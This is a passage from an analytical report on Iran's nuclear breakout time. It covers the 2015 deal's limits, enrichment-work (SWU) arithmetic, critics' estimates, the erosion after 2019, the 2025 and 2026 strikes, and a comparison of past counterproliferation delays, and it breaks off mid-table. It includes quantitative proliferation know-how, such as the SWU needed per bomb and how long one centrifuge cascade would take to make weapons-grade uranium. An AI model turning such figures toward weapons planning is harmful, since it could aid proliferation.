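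The research limits were meant to keep Iran from replacing the slow IR-1 centrifuge with a much better model. Iran could feed uranium into a few advanced machines, but it had to mix the enriched and depleted streams back together, in some cases through welded pipes. It also had to move its surplus centrifuges, including the IR-2m machines, into a monitored storage hall at Natanz.

The one-year target covered only uranium, because Iran had not finished the heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak. With its original design, Arak would have made about 6.5 kg of plutonium a year, according to estimates published by the Arms Control Association (2021). One significant quantity would have taken about 15 months of operation at that rate. The deal required Iran to fill the openings in the reactor's core vessel with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a design that makes about 1 kg a year, so that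 one significant quantity would take eight years. Iran also promised to send all of Arak's spent fuel abroad.

Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow every day. If they suspected secret work elsewhere, Iran had 14 days to satisfy them. A commission of the parties then had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it, for a total of 24 days.

### Working out the year

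Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute puts the work of making one significant quantity from natural uranium at about 5,000 SWU. When the United States calculated breakout times, it credited each IR-1 with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. Before the deal Iran was running about 9,000 of them at Natanz. Using the lower figure:

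9,000 × 0.9 = 8,100 SWU a year, and 5,000 / 8,100 = 0.62 years, or about seven months

5,060 × 0.9 = 4,554 SWU a year, and 5,000 / 4,554 = 1.1 years, or about thirteen months

The official estimate of two to three months is much shorter than seven because Iran did not have to start from natural uranium. Its stock of low-enriched uranium was enough for several bombs, and enriching one bomb's worth from 3.67% takes only about 1,800 SWU, which the same 9,000 machines could do in 2.7 months.

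The 300 kg cap took away most of this head start. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* describes 300 kg as about a quarter of the feed for one bomb. A stock of that size therefore saves about a quarter of the 3,200 SWU between the two starting points, which leaves 4,200 SWU to do. The table shows the result for each combination of centrifuges and stock.

| Centrifuges | A full bomb's worth of 3.67% uranium or more | 300 kg | Natural uranium only |
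|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 IR-1s | 2.7 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 4.7 months | 11 months | 13 months |

Cutting only Iran's centrifuges would have left it less than five months from a bomb's worth of material, and cutting only its enriched uranium stock would have left it about six months away. Together, the cuts put it about eleven months away. Iran would also have needed some time to rearrange its cascades, so the administration's claim of a year was reasonable on its own assumptions.

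The official estimate of Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months. According to *Uranium*, this assumed that Iran would use all the centrifuges it had installed, including thousands that were idle. Heinonen thought Iran could break out in four to six weeks if all its IR-1s were running. The official estimate may have been longer because it allowed time to start the idle machines.

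### Estimates shorter than a year

Heinonen and his co-author Simon Henderson doubted the figure for the IR-1's performance. In August 2014 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, said the machines yielded less than 2 SWU in practice. Heinonen and Henderson assumed he was counting the weight of the gas rather than the uranium in it, which would make his figure equal to about 1.3 SWU. On that basis they put the breakout time under the deal at seven or eight months.

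Albright's Institute for Science and International Security accepted the US figure for the IR-1 but questioned whether Iran would leave its better centrifuges in storage. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to seven months if Iran brought back its roughly 1,000 IR-2ms, which the institute considered likely in a real breakout.

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also reaches one year, but by a different calculation. It assumes a bomb with 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which takes only 4,000 SWU to produce, and puts the output of each IR-1 at 0.79 SWU a year. The smaller bomb and lower centrifuge output roughly cancel out. With the smaller bomb and the American figure for IR-1 output, 5,060 machines would need about ten and a half months. The Wisconsin Project adds that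 a moderately skilled designer might need as little as 7 kg.

Other considerations suggest that breakout would have taken longer. Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium, and its cascades were not set up to produce it. Its engineers could not have been confident of finishing on schedule.

The argument about the IR-1's output matters less than it seems, because a higher output would have shortened the breakout time both before and after the deal. At 1.3 SWU a year per machine, the breakout time would have risen from a little under two months to a little under eight. The deal made it about four times as long, whatever the output per machine.

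A more practical worry was that Iran might exceed the cap little by little. In his Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) estimated that 5,000 IR-1s would produce about 100 kg of low-enriched gas a month. Iran would have to dilute, sell or stop making the equivalent of a third of its permitted stock every month. If it kept the uranium and blamed a broken conversion plant or a late shipment, it would have enough feed for a bomb after eight or nine months, and its breakout time would be below five months. FPRI preferred a much lower limit on centrifuges because Iran could not exceed that limit without visibly installing machines.

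Albright also criticized the 24-day rule. The Arms Control Association thought Iran was very unlikely to be able to remove all traces of nuclear material in that time, but Albright pointed out that Iran had practice at removing such evidence. In 2003 inspectors caught it enriching uranium at a workshop called Kalaye Electric only because the people cleaning the building had forgotten to replace a ventilation duct. He thought Iran could clear out a plant with up to a few hundred advanced centrifuges in 24 days, but not one with thousands.

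A plant with only 300 IR-6 centrifuges would need more than two and a half years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, assuming each produced the 6.5 SWU a year that Albright's institute expects. The 24-day rule was a bigger weakness for detecting work on weapon design, because Iran could hide explosives tests that used no uranium.

### Why a year?

The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean* reports that Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in Obama's White House, discussed a one-year breakout time in an interview about a year before it became the official position. In October 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry called a breakout time of at least a year "a very clear standard" that would give other countries "the opportunity to respond", but he did not say what the response would be. Samore, quoted by FPRI, said the administration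 needed a one-year breakout time "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies".

The closest thing to a derivation of the one-year target came earlier, from Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, who estimated how much warning each possible response to an Iranian dash for a bomb would require. In *Limiting Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2011), he judged that the United States could destroy the known plants with as little as two weeks' notice, since the bombing would take only a few nights. It would prefer two or three months to gather diplomatic support, move defenses into place for its allies and deal with any crisis elsewhere. Economic pressure would take at least six months, partly because inspectors would need time to confirm that Iran had stopped.

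Heinonen estimated that inspectors might need three months to confirm a concealed violation, and Levi allowed six months for economic pressure. The total is nine months, so a one-year breakout time would leave some margin. But Levi was counting the time until Iran had a finished bomb, so some of his six months could fall after breakout, while Iran was still building the weapon. A shorter breakout time might then have been enough. Nobody appears to have published a calculation showing that other countries needed a full year.

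Some critics thought a year was too short, while others thought it was longer than necessary. The Wisconsin Project argued that new sanctions would not take hold within a year, so the deal relied on the threat of force. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* doubted that governments could detect a violation, agree about it and act in that time. *The Iran Time Bomb*, by Heinonen and others and reposted by Derasat, made a similar argument, noting that officials would first have to validate the evidence. FPRI, by contrast, saw little use for so much time. Crisis Group later also rejected the idea that a shorter breakout time made Washington less able to prevent a breakout.

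People disagreed about the one-year target largely because they had different responses in mind. A year was considerably longer than the United States needed for an air strike, but possibly too short for sanctions. The extra months were most useful if the evidence was ambiguous and allies needed persuading, as they probably would if Iran expanded its stock of enriched uranium gradually. The added time would also have let a president who did not want to bomb Iran try something else first.

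### What would happen when the limits expired

From January 2026 the deal allowed Iran to start replacing its IR-1s with better centrifuges. The pace depended on an enrichment plan that Iran gave the IAEA and the parties kept secret. In *Understanding the JCPOA*, the Arms Control Association said Iran's total capacity would stay the same through year 13, which would preserve the one-year breakout time until 2029.

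The Associated Press obtained Iran's enrichment plan in 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security published its contents. The plan allowed Iran to install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges by the end of year 13, along with one full cascade each of the IR-6 and IR-8. The institute calculated that capacity would grow from about 5,000 SWU a year to about 14,600. With about three times the capacity and the same small stock of enriched uranium, Iran's breakout time would fall from twelve months to about four by January 2029.

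The caps on the stock and the enrichment level would lapse two years later, and breakout time could then fall much further. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated about ten weeks from year 13 and less than three weeks from year 16. The year-16 estimate assumed that Iran would add centrifuges equal to 4,400 IR-1s every year after year 8. Most of that increase would come from the IR-8, which Iran had not tested with uranium. Albright told the Senate that breakout time could eventually shrink to days. President Obama told NPR in April 2015 that by years 13 to 15 breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero", although the State Department later called his words muddled, according to CNS News' *State Dep't Clarifies Obama's 'Muddled' Words on Iran Nuclear Breakout Time*.

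Defenders answered that inspections would outlast the limits. The IAEA would monitor the production of centrifuge rotors until 2036 and uranium ore until 2041, and inspectors' wider access under the Additional Protocol had no end date. A secret program would therefore need its own supply of everything from ore to centrifuges. Albright agreed that inspectors would probably notice a breakout at a declared plant but thought they might notice too late, because if Iran could make a bomb's worth of material in days, it would only have to delay the inspectors briefly.

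Inspections that outlast the deal's enrichment limits protect better against a secret plant than against a dash for a bomb at Natanz. They keep a secret plant hard to supply, but they cannot provide time to respond if the known plants can produce enough material for a bomb between two visits.

The other defense was that a decade might change the politics. Obama said outsiders would know much more about Iran's program by then, and a future president would still be able to act. Albright doubted that the United States would be in as strong a position. He noted that ten years after the 1994 freeze, North Korea was building bombs and Washington had lost its leverage. He added that people had been predicting a more moderate Iran for ten or fifteen years.

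Neither side knew how Iran's government would change. A change in the US government decided the deal's future, when Donald Trump became president in January 2017.

### The breakout time after the American withdrawal

In April 2018 Mike Pompeo, Trump's choice for secretary of state, told the Senate that he had seen no evidence of Iranian violations. Trump withdrew from the deal the next month and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for another year. In January 2019 US intelligence still put Iran's breakout time at "about one year", according to the Arms Control Association.

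From May 2019 Iran broke the limits one at a time. It told the IAEA about each step in advance and promised to reverse the steps if it got sanctions relief. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium and was running more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones. This was the gradual expansion FPRI had warned about, except that Iran did it openly.

The size of the enriched uranium stock had a large effect on breakout time. Starting with a full bomb's worth of feed, 6,100 IR-1s would need 1,800 / 5,490 of a year, or about four months. Published estimates were close to this. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* gave 3.8 months for late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. The Arms Control Association put the time at three to four months by December 2020. Under the enrichment plan,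 Iran would not have reached four months until January 2029, so the collapse of the deal brought this forward by about eight years.

Iran shortened its breakout time much further in 2021 by enriching uranium to 20% and then 60%. Iran Watch calculates that making enough weapons-grade uranium for five bombs takes about 19,500 SWU from natural uranium, 6,000 from 5% uranium and only 560 from 60% uranium. For its 60% stock, Iran had therefore already done about 97% of the enrichment work needed to go from natural to weapons-grade uranium. That stock reached 408.6 kg, or nearly ten significant quantities, before the war of June 2025.

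By 2023, American officials were estimating Iran's breakout time in days or weeks. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defense for policy, told a House committee that it was about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said it was probably one or two weeks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) estimated that Iran could break out in about a week using only four cascades of advanced centrifuges, and warned that inspectors might not notice promptly if Iran delayed their access. In June 2025 General Kurilla also estimated about a week.

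The same institute had titled an earlier report *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, because it counted 60% uranium as usable in a bomb without further enrichment. By this point breakout time was not a very informative measure, because further growth in the stock could not meaningfully shorten a breakout time of a week but did increase the number of bombs Iran could make. By September 2024 Iran could have produced enough material for nine bombs within a month.

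The deal was meant to give other governments a year's warning of a sudden dash, but Iran never made a dash. Its breakout time instead shrank over six years while those governments watched, so they had far more than a year to respond. They used some of that time for negotiations that failed to restore the limits. Breakout time alone did not determine whether they could agree on a response or whether Iran would accept their terms.

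### Why nobody could simply restore the year

Iran could have reversed much of what it did after 2019 by diluting or exporting its uranium, or by putting its new centrifuges into storage. But it could not give up what its engineers had learned by building and running thousands of advanced machines. During the original talks, Kahl wrote in *Inflection Point* that even completely dismantling Iran's plants would not remove its knowledge, and that negotiators should aim to make breakout slow and visible.

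The 2015 calculation depended on Iran's lack of experience with centrifuges more advanced than the IR-1. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz told the Senate that year that Iran was unlikely to have advanced centrifuges ready to use in ten years. Iran later stopped observing the research limits, and by June 2020 it was enriching uranium with several hundred of them.

Better centrifuges can shorten breakout time even when there are fewer of them. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Timetable* (2020) estimates that 3,000 IR-2ms running at their rated capacity could make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium in 3.2 months. The Wisconsin Project had earlier estimated ten months for the 6,104 IR-1s that the deal let Iran keep installed.

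The one-year figure also depended on the assumption that Iran would add few or no centrifuges during the breakout. Strategic Simplicity's newsletter article *Coming Up Short* argues that this no longer holds, because Iran has learned to install enough centrifuges each month to add about 6,000 SWU per year of enrichment capacity. It concludes that a return to the 2015 limits would give a breakout time of four to five months.

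A rough check supports this. Suppose Iran starts with 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and new machines start coming into use after a month at the rate the article gives. The IR-1s contribute about 380 SWU a month, and the new machines' monthly contribution grows by 500 SWU every month. Together they complete the remaining 4,200 SWU in a little over four months. The estimate depends heavily on how fast Iran can build new machines. Outsiders knew less about this after February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the wider inspection rules.

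Restoring a one-year breakout time in May 2025 would therefore have required more than the 2015 terms. Negotiators would have had to get the 60% enriched uranium removed, account for every centrifuge made since 2021, and either close the workshops that made them or set a much lower limit on the number Iran could run. Iran had refused such a limit in 2015, when it had far less to give up.

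## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about a week. Israel and the United States then fought two wars against it, partly to take that ability away. They wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants and killed many of its nuclear scientists. They did not destroy its enriched uranium, and inspectors have been unable to check that stock since the bombing began. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to many years.

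### The twelve-day war of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its nonproliferation obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the inspectors have never seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

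American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman two days later for their sixth round of talks on a new nuclear deal. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he meant to "eliminate" Iran's nuclear and missile programs. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, notes that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. In March, US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building one.

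Israel destroyed a pilot enrichment plant and the power supply at Natanz, hit uranium-processing buildings at Isfahan, and killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. Israel had no bomb that could reach the Fordow plant, which is inside a mountain. Fordow held only 16 of Iran's 126 centrifuge cascades, but it had made about nine-tenths of the country's uranium enriched to 60% in the previous quarter, based on figures in the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*.

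On 21 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz. A submarine fired about two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran kept some of its enriched uranium in tunnels. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the tunnels were too deep for even the largest American bomb, so the missiles were aimed at the entrances. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar on 23 June, after warning Washington, and a ceasefire followed.

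### The war of 2026 and the June memorandum

The ceasefire with Iran lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. The American strikes mostly hit Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry, while Israel also bombed nuclear targets. Iran retaliated by striking Gulf states and closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Pakistan helped arrange a truce in early April.

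President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, sets out its terms. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the two governments agreed that, at a minimum, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions. The two sides gave themselves an extendable 60 days to settle everything else, including whether Iran could go on enriching uranium. Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension, but Iran wanted a shorter one.

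Fighting resumed within two weeks. In early July Trump called the memorandum "over", according to ABC News' *Trump says MOU is 'over', calls Iranian leaders 'scum' following latest strikes* (2026). The memorandum's 60-day deadline passed on 17 August without an agreement, as The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* reported.

Vice President JD Vance later wrote to Tehran to propose direct talks. Iran's foreign minister called the letter positive but saw no need to meet. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on domestic matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Mediators kept carrying messages. Vesti.az's *СМИ*, citing the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, reported on 21 November that enriched uranium was still the main obstacle. Washington wanted a clear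 plan to get rid of it, and Iran refused to send it abroad. In early December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the supreme leader had not authorized talks (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)).

### What the damage estimates measure

Most of the conflicting estimates date from the two weeks after the American strikes, and Davenport collected the official ones. Two more appeared in May 2026. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reported the US intelligence agencies' view. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) summarized a more optimistic assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security. The table also includes an independent estimate by James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis,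 from CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, and two breakout estimates that CSIS published separately.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 (leaked) | "Maybe a few months" | Delay to the nuclear program |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, 25 June 2025 | "Many years" | Delay to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
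| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence, June 2025 | "Years" | Time to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, 29 June 2025 | A "matter of months" | Time to resume some enrichment |
| Pentagon, 2 July 2025 | One to two years | Delay to the program, with no measure specified |
| CSIS, 2025 | 1–3 months if Iran can use its 20% and 60% uranium, at least 6–12 if not | Breakout time |
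| Acton and Lewis, 2025 | A year | Time to a weapon |
| US intelligence, summer 2025 and May 2026 | 9–12 months, up from 3–6 before the strikes | Time to a weapon |
| Institute for Science and International Security, May 2026 | Low chance of success even over one to two years | Whether weaponization would work |

Only the US intelligence estimate gives figures for how long Iran would need to build a bomb both before and after the June 2025 strikes. The difference between the two figures implies a delay of about six months. That is close to the Defense Intelligence Agency's leaked figure, which Trump and his officials rejected and in which the agency had low confidence. The Pentagon's estimate of one to two years is much longer, but its spokesman did not explain what would take that long.

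Gabbard and Grossi could both be right. Restoring three large industrial sites might well take years, but Grossi thought Iran could have a few cascades running within months, and those would be enough to enrich its 60% uranium to weapons grade.

People who quote the Israeli estimate of "many years" often leave out its condition. According to CSIS, the Israeli commission said the setback could last if Iran did not get access to its nuclear material. Israeli officials believed the uranium was buried under Isfahan and Fordow, and if Iran can dig it out, the estimate no longer applies. CSIS also suggests that the Mossad reportedly assumed Iran would abandon the bombed sites and start elsewhere, while American analysts seemed to assume it would repair them.

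The second war, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, did not change the US intelligence estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. American strikes had focused on non-nuclear targets, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could reach. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear program, told Reuters that Iran probably kept its nuclear material in underground sites that American munitions could not penetrate.

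The Institute for Science and International Security disagreed with the unchanged American estimate, which it considered inconsistent with so much visible destruction. Using satellite images, it counted at least six confirmed nuclear-related sites destroyed in 2026 and put the total number of targets linked to weapons development at nine to twelve. It argued that the strikes had also removed people and equipment needed for the last stages of building a bomb. It noted that intelligence assessments before June 2025 had given Iran a high probability of success in under six months.

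The disagreement arises partly because the two groups estimated different things. The intelligence agencies estimated how long a bomb would take, and the institute estimated how likely the attempt was to succeed. A weakened team might be able to build a bomb in a year if everything went well, but would still probably fail. The institute's founder, David Albright, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", meaning the practical skill lost when experienced people die. That is a good reason to think the killings mattered. The satellite evidence is weaker, because an image of a ruined building doesn't show whether Iran had already moved the equipment out. The agencies have not published their reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how much they allowed for lost skills.

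American officials disagreed about enrichment. In May 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee that Iran was "a small number of weeks" from weapons-grade uranium and that weaponization would then take months, according to a Carnegie Endowment news digest. He could be right only if Iran had working centrifuges somewhere, and the Institute for Science and International Security saw no sign that enrichment had resumed.

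### What Iran still has

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the first war began, or more than ten significant quantities. The estimate is for 13 June 2025, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) points out, and the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is. It believes about half was in the Isfahan tunnels. During the first war, Iran told the agency that it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Iran stores the uranium in small canisters that are fairly easy to move.

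This stock greatly reduces the number of centrifuges Iran would need. If a single cascade of 170 IR-6 machines, one of Iran's better models, survived or could be assembled from spare parts, it would deliver about 1,100 SWU a year, at 6.5 SWU per machine. The table uses Iran Watch's figures for the work needed to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium.

| Starting material | SWU for one bomb | Time with one IR-6 cascade |
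|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 3,900 | 3½ years |
| Enriched to 5% | 1,200 | 13 months |
| Enriched to 60% | about 110 | 5 weeks |

Iran could therefore lose 125 of its 126 cascades and still make enough material for a bomb in about five weeks, if the remaining cascade was of this type and Iran could reach the uranium. Building a hidden plant would take longer than using it to make that material. CSIS cites expert estimates of about six weeks to install nine cascades of IR-6s, which could then produce enough for one weapon in five to ten days.

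Iran may have the centrifuges. Inspectors have not been able to visit the workshops that make them since February 2021, and before the first war Iran was known to be making them faster than it was installing them. It may also have an enrichment plant. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant or whether there was nuclear material in it. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnel network as much of the uranium. Another possible site is Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex two kilometers south of the Natanz plant. Neither attacker bombed it in June 2025, and construction continued there afterwards, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

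Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that none of this matters much, because the strikes destroyed the Isfahan plant that could turn uranium gas into metal, and Iran "can't do a nuclear weapon without a conversion facility". A bomb does need metal, but Iran had already made small amounts in a laboratory, so the Arms Control Association thought it could restore this step relatively quickly and might not need a specialized plant. Iran could in principle also make a crude device from its 60% uranium without enriching it further. CSIS considers this unlikely because the device would be inefficient and too large for a missile.

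### What Iran lost

Iran's known enrichment plants stopped working. Natanz had held 102 of Iran's cascades in one underground hall. Grossi thought the shock of the explosions and the loss of power had probably ruined the centrifuges at Fordow and Natanz, even where the bombs did not break through. Without those plants, Iran can't quickly add to its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The bombing may therefore have limited the size of a future arsenal more than it delayed the first weapon.

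The scientists Israel killed included Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 attack. CSIS argues that such people have skills that aren't written down in any manual, for instance in running cascades or handling uranium gas, and that replacing them takes years. Their deaths also showed how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated the program, so anyone now recruiting for a secret bomb project has to worry that someone will report it.

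Eslami maintains that Iran's own expertise will enable it to rebuild the damaged sites. He is probably right about enrichment, because Iran had run more than a hundred cascades and many engineers and technicians must know how to operate them. It is less certain that Iran has enough expertise in weapon design. Iran had done no full-scale work on a warhead since 2003, according to US intelligence and the IAEA, and some of those killed had worked in that older program.

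### Time gained and warning lost

Before 13 June 2025, the IAEA had regular access to Natanz and Fordow. Its inspectors counted the enriched uranium, so Iran could not have sent much of it to a hidden plant without their noticing. After the first strikes, Iran's parliament passed a law barring cooperation with the agency until Iran received guarantees for its plants and scientists and recognition of its right to enrich. Iran Watch (2025) reported that by November 2025 the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning it could no longer trace what had been there. Iran had agreed on a process for resuming inspections at those sites but canceled it that month, after the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

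A year later, little had improved. Since the first war, inspectors have visited only the power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. In its November 2026 report, the agency called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern", according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency also noted regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to check the uranium there as soon as possible. Its guidelines say it should verify such material every month.

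Iran replied that it could not even discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites, but that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

As long as Washington threatens force, Iran has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it isn't building a bomb. If the attackers don't know where the uranium is, they can't bomb it or send troops to seize it, and American officials considered ground raids on Isfahan in the spring of 2026. An inspector who counted the canisters would confirm their location. Iran has told the agency that it worries about leaks, and it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program.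 Threats don't suspend Iran's safeguards agreement, though, and keeping inspectors out is also convenient for a government that may have something to hide.

By the US estimate, Iran needed three to six months to make a weapon before the strikes. If inspectors had taken two weeks to notice an open dash at the declared plants, Heinonen's worst case, other governments would have had roughly two and a half to five and a half months to respond. The strikes added about six months to the time Iran needs. If a secret dash now went unnoticed for more than about six and a half months, other governments would have less warning than before the bombing.

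Nobody knows how long they would take. Israeli intelligence located scientists and military commanders at the start of both wars and might spot a new project early, but it has not led inspectors or bombers to all the uranium. Inspectors could see whether the uranium was still there, but they were never likely to see weaponization, which Iran would probably have carried out at undeclared sites.

Supporters of the strikes can also say that warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. Rubio and others argue that Iran's ruined air defenses make it easier to stop a dash for a bomb by force. That would be true of a plant near the surface but is less true of deep tunnels, where the uranium probably is. The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* likewise concludes that the war will leave Iran less able to defend itself but will not remove the danger of an Iranian bomb.

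### Has Iran become more determined?

Iranian politicians have talked more openly about nuclear weapons. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament urged a review of defense doctrine. They argued that Ali Khamenei's 2010 religious ruling covered the use of nuclear weapons, and that building and keeping them as a deterrent was "another matter", according to Iran International. In the spring of 2026, a legislator introduced a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, just before the treaty's members met in New York to review it (Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2026). Another withdrawal bill followed in September. In November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate within Iran's ruling circles, and a senior legislator called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious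 national demand' in Iran*, 2026).

None of these proposals has become policy. Iran's parliament considered leaving the treaty during the first war but chose the narrower law against cooperating with inspectors. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, told DW that there was still no full consensus for withdrawal. The government can also use legislators' threats in bargaining without carrying them out.

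In September 2026 Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that Iran would not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on the instructions of more senior officials. In his own view, Iran should leave once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing a withdrawal earlier would only bring more harm, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). His reasoning is sound, because a government that meant to build a bomb in secret would have good reason to stay in the treaty until it was ready. Iran's continued membership is therefore poor evidence of restraint.

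Iran also has fewer ways to escalate in public than it used to. It answered the 2021 sabotage at Natanz by enriching uranium to 60%. If it answered the later strikes by openly enriching to 90%, it would reveal a working plant that its enemies could then attack. It can still threaten to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty without revealing a plant.

The killing of Ali Khamenei could make Iran more or less likely to build a bomb. According to US intelligence, he had not ordered a weapon, and he had issued the ruling that the 71 legislators were trying to get around. His successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has seen Iran attacked twice when it had no bomb and was negotiating or had recently done so. He might well conclude that only a weapon would prevent a third attack, but he might also conclude that Israel would discover any attempt to build one. He allowed Pezeshkian to sign the June memorandum but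 said he himself had a "different view" of what it should contain.

### What nobody outside Iran knows

There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb. The US intelligence estimate of how long it would take is weak evidence that Iran had not decided to by May 2026. By then, more than ten months had passed since the first strikes, about as long as the analysts thought a weapon would take. If they had believed Iran was working on one, their estimate of the time remaining should have fallen, but it had not.

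That clue is only as reliable as their information. After the Osirak raid, Iraq's covert program ran for almost two years without the CIA noticing. Iran in 2026 is watched far more closely than Iraq was, but it starts with enough uranium enriched to 60% for ten bombs, which Iraq never had.

It is also unclear who would make the decision. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has gained influence since the war, and American officials are unsure who leads the negotiating team. Iran may not have decided anything. Its leaders could be digging out the uranium and repairing centrifuges to keep the option open, as South Korea and Taiwan did with their own programs in the 1970s. That work would look much like the first steps of a dash for a bomb in satellite images.

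Counting the uranium would resolve more uncertainty than any other single step. If all 440.9 kg is still in the canisters at 60% enrichment, Iran has not got far in any dash for a bomb. If a few dozen kilograms are missing, Iran may already have enough uranium for a weapon at an undiscovered plant. The IAEA says it could send inspectors at short notice.

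## When delay paid: the cases compared

Nobody can yet judge the strikes on Iran, because nobody outside the country knows what happened to the uranium. The earlier delays are over and can be compared. South Korea and Taiwan count as one case in the table, since the United States used much the same methods on both. Iran has three rows, for the sabotage, the 2015 deal and the bombing.

| Case | Time gained | Resolve | What outsiders could see | Routes left open | Use of the time | Outcome |
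|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan, from 1975 | Perhaps nine years in Taiwan, unknown in South Korea | Persisted, then faded under new leaders | More in Taiwan, through inspections and an informant | Reactors, but no plant to separate plutonium | American pressure and reassurance | No bomb |
| Osirak, 1981 | Probably none | Hardened | Much less | Uranium enrichment | Little, until Iraq invaded Kuwait | No bomb; war and inspections ended the program |
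| North Korea's freeze, 1994 | Eight years without new plutonium | Unclear | More at Yongbyon, little elsewhere | Stored fuel rods, uranium enrichment | Little diplomacy until 2000; North Korea acquired centrifuges | First test in 2006, about 60 warheads by 2026 |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | About five years | No sign of hardening | Little change | None that Syria could build alone | Nothing planned; civil war from 2011 | No bomb, no known second attempt |
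| Sabotage in Iran, 2008–2021 | A few months from Stuxnet, a year at most | Possibly hardened | Less from 2021 | All of them | Sanctions and talks | Enrichment kept growing |
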